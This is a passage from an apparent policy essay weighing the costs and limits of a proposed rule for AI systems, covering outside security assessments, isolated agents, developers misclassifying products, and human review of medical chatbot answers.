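Checking takes skilled people, who are scarce. The EU chapter describes a serious outside attacker as comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. If assessors used ten people for three months to imitate that threat, each assessment would take 2.5 person-years. Two assessments a year for each of 5 to 15 developers would need 25 to 75 full-time assessors, not counting anyone who tests tendencies. The largest developers could easily afford this, but a new competitor might not be able to.

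Limits also make agents less useful, as the tests of CaMeL showed. Isolated agents can't look things up on the internet. A company that obeys the rule may also lose business to a competitor in a country without it.

Developers would have an incentive to argue that their product belongs in a higher row of the table, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX with its assumption about pilots. An outsider would therefore have to check the classification as well as the limits. A passed check could also make people careless about flaws the assessors missed.

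The rule is probably too strict for some harms that affect one person at a time. Bad medical advice can do permanent damage, and the only firm blocking point is a clinician who approves each answer. If a chatbot gives a million answers a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews would require more than 4,000 clinicians working eight-hour days. The service would close, and some patients would be worse off without it. Regulators already approve drugs with rare but irreversible side effects, based on trials that measure how often harm occurs and compare it with the benefit. They could approve a medical chatbot the same way, with a gradual release and close monitoring, because a high error rate would show up after a limited number of injuries.

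That reasoning fails when one mistake can hurt thousands of people at once, or when every copy of a model can make the same mistake on the same day. A regulator who adopted the rule would therefore need to consider how many people a single failure could harm, and how severe and permanent the harm would be.
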